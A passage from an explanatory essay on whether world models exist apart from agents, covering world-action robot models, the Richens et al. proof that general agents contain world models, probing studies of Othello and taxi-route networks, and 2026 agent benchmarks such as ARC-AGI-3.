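A language model that hasn't been trained as an agent does well on the four tests. Its objective is prediction, anyone with access can prompt it, and it doesn't pursue an outcome of its own, though it can imitate people who do. The weights test is harder to judge, since the same weights also hold the policies of the people it imitates. The objective also has a gap, because standard pretraining teaches a model how text continues without directly training it on what an action changes (*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, 2026).

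Turning the model into an agent changes what it can predict. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models became worse at predicting arbitrary documents after developers tuned them with human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long, coherent answer requires a kind of blueprint, which the tuned models build from phrases that recur across their answers to the same prompt. The models put most of their probability on these phrases, and so give too little to other text a person might write.

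The models in that experiment are old, and a result from *Qwen-AgentWorld* suggests the opposite. Training a language model to predict how computer environments respond also improved the predictions in its reasoning when it worked as an agent, from 69.9% correct to 78.3%. In one task, a mail server was rejecting messages to unknown recipients. The trained model correctly predicted that changing the server's delivery routes wouldn't help, because the server checks recipients first. The model then fixed the right setting.

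The two results are compatible because they measure different things. An agent could get better at predicting the effects of its own actions but worse at predicting what a stranger would write, and a universal model has to do both. But developers can keep a copy of the model from before the agent training, so a separate predictor can exist as an intermediate product even if nobody sells it.

A simulator that a language model steers is easier to classify. *PiL-World* (2026) describes a video simulator for testing robot policies without moving a real robot. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. It outputs a short sequence of movements, the simulator generates the camera views that would result, and the policy uses those views to output the next sequence.

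The combination of simulator and policy behaves like an agent, but its goal comes entirely from the instruction to the policy. You could swap in a policy with a different goal without changing the simulator, so the simulator counts as separate. Google's Genie 4 similarly takes its actions from outside. If you want the simulator to help choose actions, you can add the preferences from outside too. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) describes how an external value model scores the futures generated by DreamDojo, a simulator trained on first-person video of people.

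### One distribution behind policies and world models

Zhu offers an account that covers all of these cases. The joint distribution of an action a and the next observation o′, given the history h and the goal g, splits into a policy and a world model, as described earlier. It also splits a second way:

π(a | h, g) × p(o′ | h, a, g) = p(o′ | h, g) × p(a | h, o′, g)

The left side contains the policy and the world model, which is also called a *forward model* in this context. The first factor on the right predicts what will happen next without taking the action as input. The last factor is an *inverse model*, which infers what action led to a given result.

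Suppose a person drives the mail-room robot by remote control and picks the short corridor 60% of the time. The carts block each corridor as often as before, so the logs show these proportions:

| | Clear run | Cart in the way | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Long corridor | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

You can read every kind of model off this table:

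- The policy is the right-hand column: 60% short, 40% long.
- The forward model comes from dividing a row by its total. In the short corridor, the chance of a cart is 0.18 / 0.60 = 30%.
- The prediction without an action is the bottom row, a 20% chance of a cart.
- The inverse model comes from dividing a column by its total. If there was a cart in the way, the robot was in the short corridor with probability 0.18 / 0.20 = 90%.

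Both splits give the same joint probability for the action and result: 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. A language model learns the first split from logs that put each action before its result, and the second from logs that put the result first.

### World-action models

*Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) explains that robotics engineers used to train a world model first and then a small separate policy that read its output, so learning to predict never changed the policy's weights. Some now build *world-action models*, which learn the joint distribution of future observations and actions in one system. One attraction is that predicting video gives the network far more to learn from than predicting actions alone. Zhu notes that a robot arm's action may be seven numbers, while a camera image can contain millions of pixel values.

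One of these models, Nvidia's Cosmos 3, can run as a forward model, as an inverse model, or as a policy that predicts video and action together, according to *HWAM* (2026). The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) also describes systems whose video predictor and action module are separate, so engineers can train them on different data. It warns that a fully joint model inherits the difficulties of predicting both video and action.

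Ye, Ge and colleagues at Nvidia built DreamZero, a joint model with 14 billion parameters, from an existing video generator (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026). They trained it on about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot, then tested it in unfamiliar places with unfamiliar objects, giving partial credit for unfinished tasks. On kinds of task in the training data, DreamZero averaged 62.2%, compared with 27.4% for the best vision-language-action model. On ten new kinds, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it averaged 39.5%, compared with 16.3%. Adding 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, with no record of actions, raised its score on those nine from 38.3% to 54.3%.

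Most of DreamZero's failures began in the predicted video. When the video showed the wrong plan, the robot carried it out accurately. DreamZero generates the video from an instruction, before it selects an action, so the video doesn't quite count as the output of a world model. In Zhu's terms, the video is drawn from p(o′ | h, g), and it shows roughly what would have happened if a person had followed the instruction. DreamZero can't predict what would happen if the robot pushed the cup instead, unless someone writes the push as an instruction.

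The gap in scores doesn't isolate the benefit of learning to predict, because the systems DreamZero was compared with started from models trained on still images and text. In *Fast-WAM*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They trained a robot policy to predict video as well as actions, then removed the video prediction when the robot was acting. On a benchmark of more than 50 two-armed tasks, it succeeded 91.8% of the time. Predicting video while acting seemed unnecessary, since two versions that still did so scored 90.6% and 91.3%. Learning to predict video did help, since a version never trained to do it scored 83.8%.

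That second finding does not hold in unfamiliar settings. In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of policy on a large and varied set of robot recordings, then tested them in environments they hadn't seen. In simulation, the policy that generated a future before acting succeeded in 96.7% of trials, and the one that didn't succeeded in 9.2%. On real robots, the figures were 80.0% and 13.3%. The two policies scored within about a point of each other on a standard benchmark close to the training data, which is probably why Yuan and colleagues saw no difference.

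Kapoor and colleagues then found a compromise: a system that runs the video network once and passes its internal activity to the policy. This activity carries enough information to pick out one possible future, so the system never has to generate the images. It came close to the success rate of full video prediction with about a sixth of the delay. A system like this depends on a world model at every step but produces no prediction that an outsider could read.

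### Does the distinction survive?

One could argue from these results that the dispute rests on a false contrast, because policies and world models are parts of one distribution, a single network can learn both, and training on one improves the other. A world model would then be no more separate from an agent than a table's rows are from its columns. Zhu comes close to this view, calling the two "distinct but closely related capabilities" that don't need separate models.

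The mathematics still gives a reason to distinguish the forward model from the rest of the joint distribution, because only the forward model stays the same when the driver's habits change. Suppose the person driving the mail-room robot starts taking the short corridor only 10% of the time. The overall chance of meeting a cart falls from 20% to 7.5%. If there is a cart, the chance that the robot was in the short corridor falls from 90% to 40%. But the robot still meets carts 30% of the time in the short corridor and 5% of the time in the long one, because those rates describe the building. (This assumes that the logs include whatever the driver saw before choosing.) If the driver never uses the long corridor, its row contains only zeros, and the joint distribution holds no information about what would happen there. A network could then imitate that driver perfectly without having learned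 the part of the world model that a driver with other goals would need.

Systems with the same mathematics also differ in what people can do with them. In its forward mode, Cosmos 3 takes an action and returns the predicted result, so an outside user could compare plans with it. DreamZero takes an instruction and returns movements along with a video of the intended result. Yuan and colleagues' robot, once deployed, returns only movements. Only the first kind of access would help someone who wants to know what a new tax or bridge would do.

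The weights test should therefore count least. MuZero's model has its own weights but is of almost no use outside MuZero, while a network that shares its weights with a policy can still work as a simulator. If somebody released a universal model that shared weights with a policy before AGI, and it had a prediction mode that served no goal, it would be fair to call the stand-alone view right in substance. The component view would be right if the best knowledge of the world were available only through an agent's actions or through advice from a system with its own goals.

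Shared weights do make the goals test harder to pass, because training on actions could distort the predictions. But there is a direct way to look for this. Once the situation and the action are fixed, the goal should make no difference to the result:

p(o′ | h, a, g₁) = p(o′ | h, a, g₂)

One test is to ask the model how likely a cart is to be in the short corridor, first for a robot in a hurry and then for a manager who wants to prove that the corridor is always clear. If the answer drops from 30% to 20%, the asker's goal has influenced the forecast. This test would catch a model that adjusts its forecasts to suit whoever is asking, but not one with a fixed goal of its own that biases both answers equally.

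## The proof that a general agent must contain a world model

DreamZero predicts video because its engineers trained it to. The habit-driven mail-room robot learned to act well from two averages, without a model, and some researchers hope to reach general agents by scaling up that kind of learning. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a general agent trained this way would still contain a world model. If an agent does well enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, one can recover the transition function of its environment from its choices alone, to within a known error. This theorem is the closest thing to a proof of the component view, but it doesn't establish everything the view claims.

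### What the theorem assumes

The environment is a controlled Markov process, which means that the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. Richens and colleagues also assume that:

- the number of states is finite, and there are at least two actions;
- the transition probabilities never change;
- the agent can eventually get from any state to any other;
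- the agent observes the full state.

The mail-room building fits if you treat the placement of carts as purely random, so that the state includes only where the robot is and whether a cart is blocking it. The cleaners' habits must also never change.

A simple goal specifies states or actions that must occur now, at the next step, or eventually. A *composite goal* combines simple ones in a fixed order or as alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence, so if the repair takes six steps, the depth is six.

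The agent's policy picks one definite action for each goal and history. The agent has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every composite goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least (1 − δ) times the highest any agent could achieve. If the best possible robot would complete a delivery 60% of the time, a robot with δ = 0.1 must complete it at least 54% of the time. The proof assumes nothing else about the agent, such as how it was trained or whether any part of its network makes predictions.

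For any such agent with n greater than 1, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, and the error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

### Reading a probability off the robot's choices

The proof is a recipe for extracting the estimate. Suppose you want to find out how often carts block the short corridor, and all you can do is set the robot goals and look at its first action. You tell it to do either of these:

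- Take the short corridor now, and then meet a cart *at most* k times in 100 further trips down it.
- Take the long corridor now, and then meet a cart *more than* k times in 100 further trips down the short one.

The opening move only commits the robot to one of the alternatives. After that, the robot can always come back to the mail room for another trip, and each trip has a fresh 30% chance of a cart, so no later choice can improve its odds. The opening move is therefore a bet on how many carts will turn up:

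| k | Chance of at most k carts | Chance of more than k carts | Better opening move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.7% | 98.3% | Long corridor |
| 29 | 46.2% | 53.8% | Long corridor |
| 30 | 54.9% | 45.1% | Short corridor |
| 40 | 98.8% | 1.2% | Short corridor |

The better bet changes at k = 30, which is the median number of carts. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by the number of trips to get an estimate of 29.5/100 = 0.295, when the true value is 0.3. The robot never has to make the trips, because you only need its first move for each k. Trying every k takes about a hundred questions, or about seven if each question halves the remaining range. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives you the whole transition function.

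A less capable robot may sometimes take the worse bet, but only when the two bets are close enough. With δ = 0.1, it may take the worse bet only if that bet's chance of success is at least 90% of the better one's. The ratio is 46.2/53.8, or 86%, at k = 29 and 82% at k = 30, so this robot still has to switch at exactly 30. With δ = 0.5, the switch could come anywhere from 28 to 32. Even a robot with δ = 0.9, which may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one, has to switch between 24 and 36, which gives an estimate between 0.235 and 0.355.

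The general bound comes from the same reasoning. Let X be the number of carts in m tries, and let k* be the value at which the agent switches. The agent's choices on either side of the switch imply that P(X ≤ k*) and P(X ≥ k*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which for a perfect agent is one half. Chebyshev's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how likely X is to land far from its average, mP. This means that k* can't be far from the average either:

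|k* − mP| ≤ √( mP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) )

Each try adds two subgoals and the opening move adds one, so m tries make a goal of depth n = 2m + 1. Dividing both sides by m and replacing m with (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

### How accurate the model has to be

For a failure rate of 0.1, the theorem allows these errors:

| True probability P | Goal depth n | Number of tries | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
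| 0.5 | 51 | 25 | 0.105 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 100 | 0.053 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 25 | 0.021 |
| 0.01 | 201 | 100 | 0.010 |

Quadrupling the number of tries halves the error bound, so for any failure rate below 1, the agent's model must be as accurate as you like if the goals are deep enough. The bound is loose for capable agents. For the robot with δ = 0.1 in the example above, it allows an error of 0.048, but the estimate was off by only 0.005.

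Rare events are harder to estimate. At depth 51, the error allowed for an event with a 1% chance is twice the probability itself. In 25 tries, the event has a 78% chance of never happening, so even a perfect agent bets on zero occurrences, and you would estimate its probability as zero. The agent would make the same bets if the event were impossible or had a chance as high as 2.7%. Even with a perfect agent, it takes at least 69 tries for the bets to distinguish a 1% event from an impossible one, and about 700,000 for a one-in-a-million event.

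Richens and colleagues accept that agents with limited horizons may need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. A universal model with that limitation would have a serious gap, because it could miss rare events such as bank runs and pandemics.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount, and then used a simpler set of bets to recover the transition function. With goals of depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least training and 0.034 for those with the most.

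Every agent failed some goals outright, which makes δ equal to 1. The theorem guarantees nothing at that value, but the recovery still worked. The average error fell roughly as n^(−1/2), the rate in the theorem, though n here is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate was at most 4%. This is encouraging because no realistic agent would succeed at every goal.

However, these agents were built with a world model. Each learned a transition function from its random steps and planned with it, and the researchers gave the recovery method only the resulting choices. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find an existing model, but it doesn't test the more surprising implication that an agent would acquire a model even if its designers didn't give it one. The agents' own models probably also limited how far the error could fall. For the agents with the most training,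 going from depth 100 to depth 600 reduced it only from 0.032 to 0.031.

### Agents with immediate goals, or only one

A second theorem in the paper covers *myopic* agents, which pursue only goals about the next state. If you ask the mail-room robot to meet a cart on its next move, it takes the short corridor, because a 30% chance is better than a 5% chance. It would do the same if the chances were 90% and 5%, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that a perfect myopic agent's choices are compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any given transition probability. Such an agent only has to know which action is best, while an agent with longer goals must also know how much better it is.

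An agent with one long-term goal is in between. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much such an agent's policy reveals about its environment. They treat every possible transition function as equally likely, then ask how far the best policy for some reward narrows them down. With N states and M actions there are M^N possible policies, and each is best in an equal share of environments. Learning which one is best therefore provides exactly N × log₂M bits of information, for any reward that isn't the same in every state.

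For 20 states and 5 actions, that is 46 bits, about as much as six characters of text. The transition function of such an environment has 1,900 independent probabilities. So an agent could be perfect at its one goal with only a small part of a world model, which is consistent with how narrow MuZero's model is. Harwood and colleagues also find the composite goals in the original theorem unnatural, and few people would indeed ask a robot to meet a cart at most 30 times. But the argument for a full model depends on the agent having many goals, whether or not they are natural.

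### Random choices and hidden states

Real agents often choose at random and rarely see the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

If the agent randomizes its choices, the proof works only when the failure rate δ is below 0.5. An agent that flips a coin on every bet wins at least half as often as the best agent, so at δ = 0.5 it would count as competent without knowing anything about carts. When δ is below 0.5, the error still shrinks to zero as goals get deeper, but the bound is weaker. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 201, the bound is 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomize.

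Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. Written as a composite goal, "at most 30 carts in 100 trips" lists every order in which the carts could come, and there are about 3 × 10^25 orders with exactly 30 carts. Cifuentes instead uses goals with two alternatives, such as several carts in a row or several clear trips in a row. The robot should prefer two carts in a row (9%) to ten clear trips in a row (2.8%), but it should prefer ten clear trips in a row to three carts in a row (2.7%). These two choices narrow the chance of a cart to between 24.5% and 30.2%.

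The result for hidden states holds even for a robot that can't see anything, because the goals still refer to the true states and there is no time limit. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually go down the short corridor 100 times, so it can achieve a goal without knowing that it has, and its best opening bet still depends on how common carts are. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if goals refer only to what the agent observes. If every place looks the same, for example, the best policy doesn't depend on the transition probabilities. A penalty for delay might also make the result fail. The extension is correct, but we can infer little from it about a real robot with a poor camera and a deadline.

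*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) gives a more realistic version, in which goals concern future observations and the failure rate is averaged over many goals. To do well, an agent must have different memories of two pasts whenever they call for opposite and confident bets. But even-money bets no longer reveal the probabilities. Nayebi constructs two environments that have different probabilities but the same best bet in every case. To recover the probabilities, you have to vary the odds, for instance by offering the robot a choice between betting on a cart and taking a lottery ticket that wins 20% of the time.

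Averaging weakens the guarantee. In Nayebi's bound for fully observed environments, an average failure rate of 0.1 allows an average error of at least 0.1, however deep the goals are. Since every agent in the 20-state experiment failed some goals completely, this weaker guarantee is the one that could apply to real agents.

### Why the good regulator theorem proves less

People often cite an older paper for the same conclusion, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, such as a thermostat. Richens and colleagues explain that the paper shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state with one definite action. Conant and Ashby interpret this list of responses as a model of the system.

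The list can be trivial, since the response can be the same in every state. A robot that always takes the long corridor would count as a model of the building, even though you can't learn from it how often carts block either corridor. The newer theorem is about transition probabilities that someone can extract and check against the real ones.

The proof also differs from classic theorems on rational choice, such as Leonard Savage's. Savage showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent enough acts *as if* they had certain beliefs and were maximizing some measure of value, but those beliefs could be completely wrong. Richens and colleagues assume an agent's success in the real environment rather than consistent preferences, so the model they recover has to be roughly accurate.

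### Changed environments and causal models

Two of the same researchers, Richens and Everitt, had already proved something similar about agents that cope with changes in their environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) considers an agent that makes a single decision and still chooses well after *interventions*, which are actions that set or alter some variable from outside. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects, and the doctor can't experiment on the patients. To keep making good decisions, there and after any other change of this kind, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and symptoms are causally related.

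Richens and Everitt prove that the choices of such an agent are almost always enough to reconstruct the whole network of causes behind the outcome it cares about. The error in the reconstruction grows in proportion to the agent's failure rate when that rate is small. The theorem also makes the demanding assumptions that the agent knows which change has occurred and does well after changes to any of the variables. It further assumes that the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so it covers diagnosis and prediction but not steering a robot.

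Coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose carts and wet-floor signs always appear in the corridor at the same time step. The transition function gives the probability that both appear, which is all a robot needs to plan any delivery, but it doesn't show which causes the other. The robot would need to know that to predict whether the carts will disappear too if the manager bans the signs.

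Nayebi also points out that even an exact transition function doesn't settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. A robot that met a cart in the short corridor at noon can know that the long corridor is blocked 5% of the time, but not whether it was blocked at noon. By the earlier measure of completeness, the theorem covers actions the agent could take next, but only part of what people want to know about actions it didn't take.

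### What the theorem does for the component view

The theorem supports part of the component view. If an AGI could achieve deep goals in every field, it would have to contain a model of every field, at least for events that aren't too rare. But the component view also claims that knowledge this broad will exist only inside such an agent, so nobody could have the model without the agent. The theorem doesn't address that claim, because it shows only that such an agent must contain a model. A model can exist without any agent, as the four-row table of corridors does.

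The recovery method extracts a stand-alone model from an agent, in the form of a table of probabilities that has no goals and that any other planner could use. It is far too slow outside toy environments because it needs separate questions for every combination of state, action and next state, and a building with 50 doors that can each be open or shut already has about 10^15 states. Richens and colleagues hope for faster methods, partly because people could use the extracted models to check whether an agent's plans are safe. If such methods arrived, a universal model could exist separately soon after the first general agent, but the stand-alone view requires the model to exist before that agent.

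The researchers' own conclusions are closer to LeCun's programme than to the component view. Their conference poster, *General agents need world models*, declares that there is "No model-free path to AGI" and urges people to focus on learning good world models. They also argue that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world, and possibly much harder. If they are right, the model can't be the harder of the two to obtain, which should encourage anyone trying to build it first. It doesn't follow that the model will come first, because training an agent might still be the cheapest way to learn it. (A later section discusses what an agent can find out by acting that recordings don't show.)

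The theorem's assumptions fit the open world badly. Real probabilities drift, and many actions can't be undone, so the agent often can't return to the same state and try again. Social events fit worst, because a central bank can't raise interest rates 100 times from the same starting economy, and no two elections start from the same state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that where it isn't feasible to learn the dynamics, nothing guarantees that an agent will succeed at long-horizon goals, and it would have to learn as it goes. The theorem applies only to agents that meet its competence bound. It doesn't show that such an agent will ever exist, and nobody has shown that any deployed system meets the bound.

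A competent agent may not need a model of everything. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici et al., 2026), which Richens co-wrote, proves a version of the theorem for agents that are competent with only some of the possible actions. Such agents must have an accurate model of those actions, but the theorem doesn't show that they must model the others.

Khetarpal and colleagues also found that a smaller model can be more useful. They used a language model to predict the results of moving three blocks on a simulated table, with up to four simulations per search. A search over all moves never found a solution. When the language model first narrowed the options to moves that seemed feasible, the search found one after 2.75 simulations on average. The test had only four runs, but it illustrates why an efficient agent might leave much of the world out of its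 model. AGI would have to handle nearly every field of work, so the gaps in its model would mostly concern events that nobody needs to predict for work.

Finally, the theorem shows that an agent's choices contain information about its world, but not that the agent plans with that information. Suppose a robot's memory were an enormous list of the right opening move for every possible goal. Anyone could work out the 30% figure from where the moves in the list change, but no part of the robot would ever predict a cart. The robot would have a world model only in a very weak sense, though Zhu also recognizes this sense, noting that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. A real network couldn't store such a list, because the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with depth. It is much more likely to have some compact way of predicting consequences, but researchers have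 to look inside the network to confirm that.

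## What has been found inside language models and agents

Researchers were looking for world models inside networks before Richens and colleagues proved their theorem. The best-known early result is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), for which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on transcripts of Othello games. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip any of the opponent's discs that they enclose in a line. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, C5", without the rules or any hint that the moves referred to a board. From these lists, the network learned to predict which moves could legally come next.

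### An Othello board inside a network

As a network processes a game, it computes long lists of numbers called *activations*. Li's team trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that take activations as input, to predict whether a given square was empty, black or white. The probes got nearly every square right and did far better than probes on an untrained network.

Activations can hold information that never affects the output, so the team tested whether the network uses the board. They edited the activations until the probes read one disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. It predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for positions that no real game could reach, so the network can't have memorized them.

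In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler representation of the board in the same network. The network tracks whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) found that several other language models had learned similar board features.

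This network isn't an agent. It was trained to predict moves in games made up of random legal moves, and nothing in its training rewarded winning. World knowledge can therefore form as a by-product of prediction in a system without goals, which supports the view that a world model could exist separately from an agent. However, Othello is a very simple world, with fixed rules and no hidden information.

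### A taxi network that loses its way

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, warned that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly and still have learned very little about the game. For example, in a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full, so a program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

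Researchers looked for harder tests, using directions for taxi rides between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each set of directions listed a start, a destination and a series of turns, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from slightly varied shortest routes, and a third from routes that wandered at random.

Two different routes can end at the same corner with the same destination still ahead. Someone who knows the map would accept the same onward directions after either route, and the *compression* score measures how often the network does too. In a detour test, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones and checked whether it could still reach the destination by real streets.

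| Training routes | Compression score | Valid rides, no detours | Valid rides, 10% of turns replaced | Valid rides, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

All three networks predicted a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. But the map Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the best network's routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. They also added random errors to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's own errors, and the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

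Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree, at least about the network trained on random routes. They found a distinct activation pattern for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections, those patterns identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the taxi's location in the network, much as Li's team had flipped discs, by swapping in the pattern for a different intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new intersection. It did so in 8% of trials when they inserted the pattern for a random intersection, and never without an edit.

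According to Beckmann and colleagues, the network has a good map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's location on it. The patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activations, so they overlap. The signal for the current location weakens when a taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination, which almost never happens in the training data. The network can then confuse one intersection with another and choose a turn that doesn't exist. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal throughout a ride, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a detour test that forced the least likely legal turn three-quarters of the time, success rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

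The edits are strong evidence that the network contains the map and uses it. But even with the extra help, the network failed on more than a quarter of the detour rides, so having a good map inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network will predict well.

The reply also doesn't hold for the other two networks. The same method could read only 12.7% of intersections at that accuracy in the network trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained on varied shortest routes. Both networks represented the rough direction to the destination, which is enough for a driver who never leaves the best route. Vafa and colleagues saw the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games passed their tests and one trained on championship games failed them. The random taxi routes were also the largest dataset, at 91 million, but quantity probably isn't the whole explanation,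 because training on 31 million varied shortest routes hardly helped. Skilled people rarely make bad moves, so records of their behaviour contain little information about where bad moves lead.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa also worked on *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which tests for a world model in another way. It gives a trained network a few examples of a new but related task and looks at how the network extrapolates from them. In the main experiment, a network learned to predict the paths of simulated planets. The researchers then trained it to output the force on each planet. If the network already represented gravity, this should have been easy, because Newton's law gives the force from the two masses and the distance between them:

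F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The network learned to predict orbits accurately without learning why planets follow them. It got the forces wrong, and the formulas that best described its forces changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

That paper then explains the failure and mostly fixes it. After the researchers treated positions as continuous numbers instead of tokens and added noise during training, the network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler did. To get Newton's forces, they also had to limit the network to the most recent positions. A network given a long history can predict the next position by fitting an ellipse through the past ones, but a network given only the last few has to compute the planet's acceleration.

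Both kinds of network predict an undisturbed planet well. Their predictions would differ if the sun's mass doubled, because the law of gravity would still apply but the old ellipse would not. A universal model needs the law, since people would mostly ask it about changes. *From Kepler to Newton* shows that a network can learn such a law from prediction alone, but the researchers knew which law they wanted and chose the restriction that led to it. In a field where nobody knows the law, researchers would have to guess which restriction to use.

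### Agents in games they have never seen

The taxi and orbit networks were small, and each learned from only one kind of data. Today's general agents are language models with far broader training, and researchers mostly test them by observing how they behave in worlds with unfamiliar rules.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player must learn what the controls do, work out the goal and then reach it. Human testers could solve every game. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a typical person, so trying everything leads to a low score.

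When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which came out shortly afterwards. The later scores are from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
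| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of this rise comes from changes in the test set-up. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, scored 62.7% when it could keep only its own written notes between turns, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported during an earlier dispute that François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers the second arrangement fair because it is a general feature available to every customer. Even 62.7% is a large improvement in six months.

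Success almost certainly requires a world model of each game. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, which would be very hard without predicting what an action will do. Its notes also show a model directly, recording where objects are, how they interact and which moves must happen in what order, in a shorthand Astra made up for each game. In a version of the test where it could run code, Astra wrote programs that modelled fights and moving guards in a maze game, and another that compared its predictions with what happened.

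These games have fixed rules, no randomness and clear goals. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world, and that Astra's result doesn't make it AGI.

### Finding unfamiliar laws of physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to produce an explicit world model. It contains 22 simulated worlds whose physics differs from ours. In some, gravity fades unusually fast with distance or a force periodically reverses. Others have invisible particles or extra dimensions. An agent places test particles, observes their motion with some measurement noise, and repeats this for a limited number of rounds. It then submits a written explanation and a Python program that predicts new trajectories. The agent passes if the program's error is under 10% of the natural variation in the trajectories and the explanation scores at least 90% against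 an expert's marking guide.

An agent must submit a program that is itself a world model, so it can't pass by reflex. The strongest of the 11 models in the original study passed about half of the worlds. They consistently failed where they had to infer something hidden, such as an extra species of particle. The model with the most accurate predictions didn't have the best explanations, so a model can fit the data and still explain them incorrectly. *A bittersweet lesson in the learning* (amorehead, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 had taken a clear lead on the public leaderboard by July.

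A newer benchmark, *Unsatz* (2026), has 80 worlds from 20 domains. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while the other seven models solved between 17 and 24. Astra solved 39 of the 64 worlds without randomness, while a set of classical and neural-network methods together solved 14.

Most failures came from scientific errors rather than careless ones. Agents often found which hidden quantities mattered but missed the equations that governed them. Even when given the hidden quantities, four agents failed 55 of 72 attempts. Agents also tended to keep whichever revision of a theory best fitted the data they already had, without checking it on new predictions.

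### Language models driving a humanoid robot

Both benchmarks let an agent work in text and code. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking company, had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while a separate controller kept it balanced. The models had five practice runs per task and could save instructions, then faced new room layouts and lighting (Laurente-Ticong, *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*).

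GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of 100 attempts. It had perfect results on a toy piano, an abacus and a conveyor belt, and all nine models steered around packages in a warehouse without trouble. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got five dishes into the rack. The main problem was grasping. Whenever a robot moved a box to a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms.

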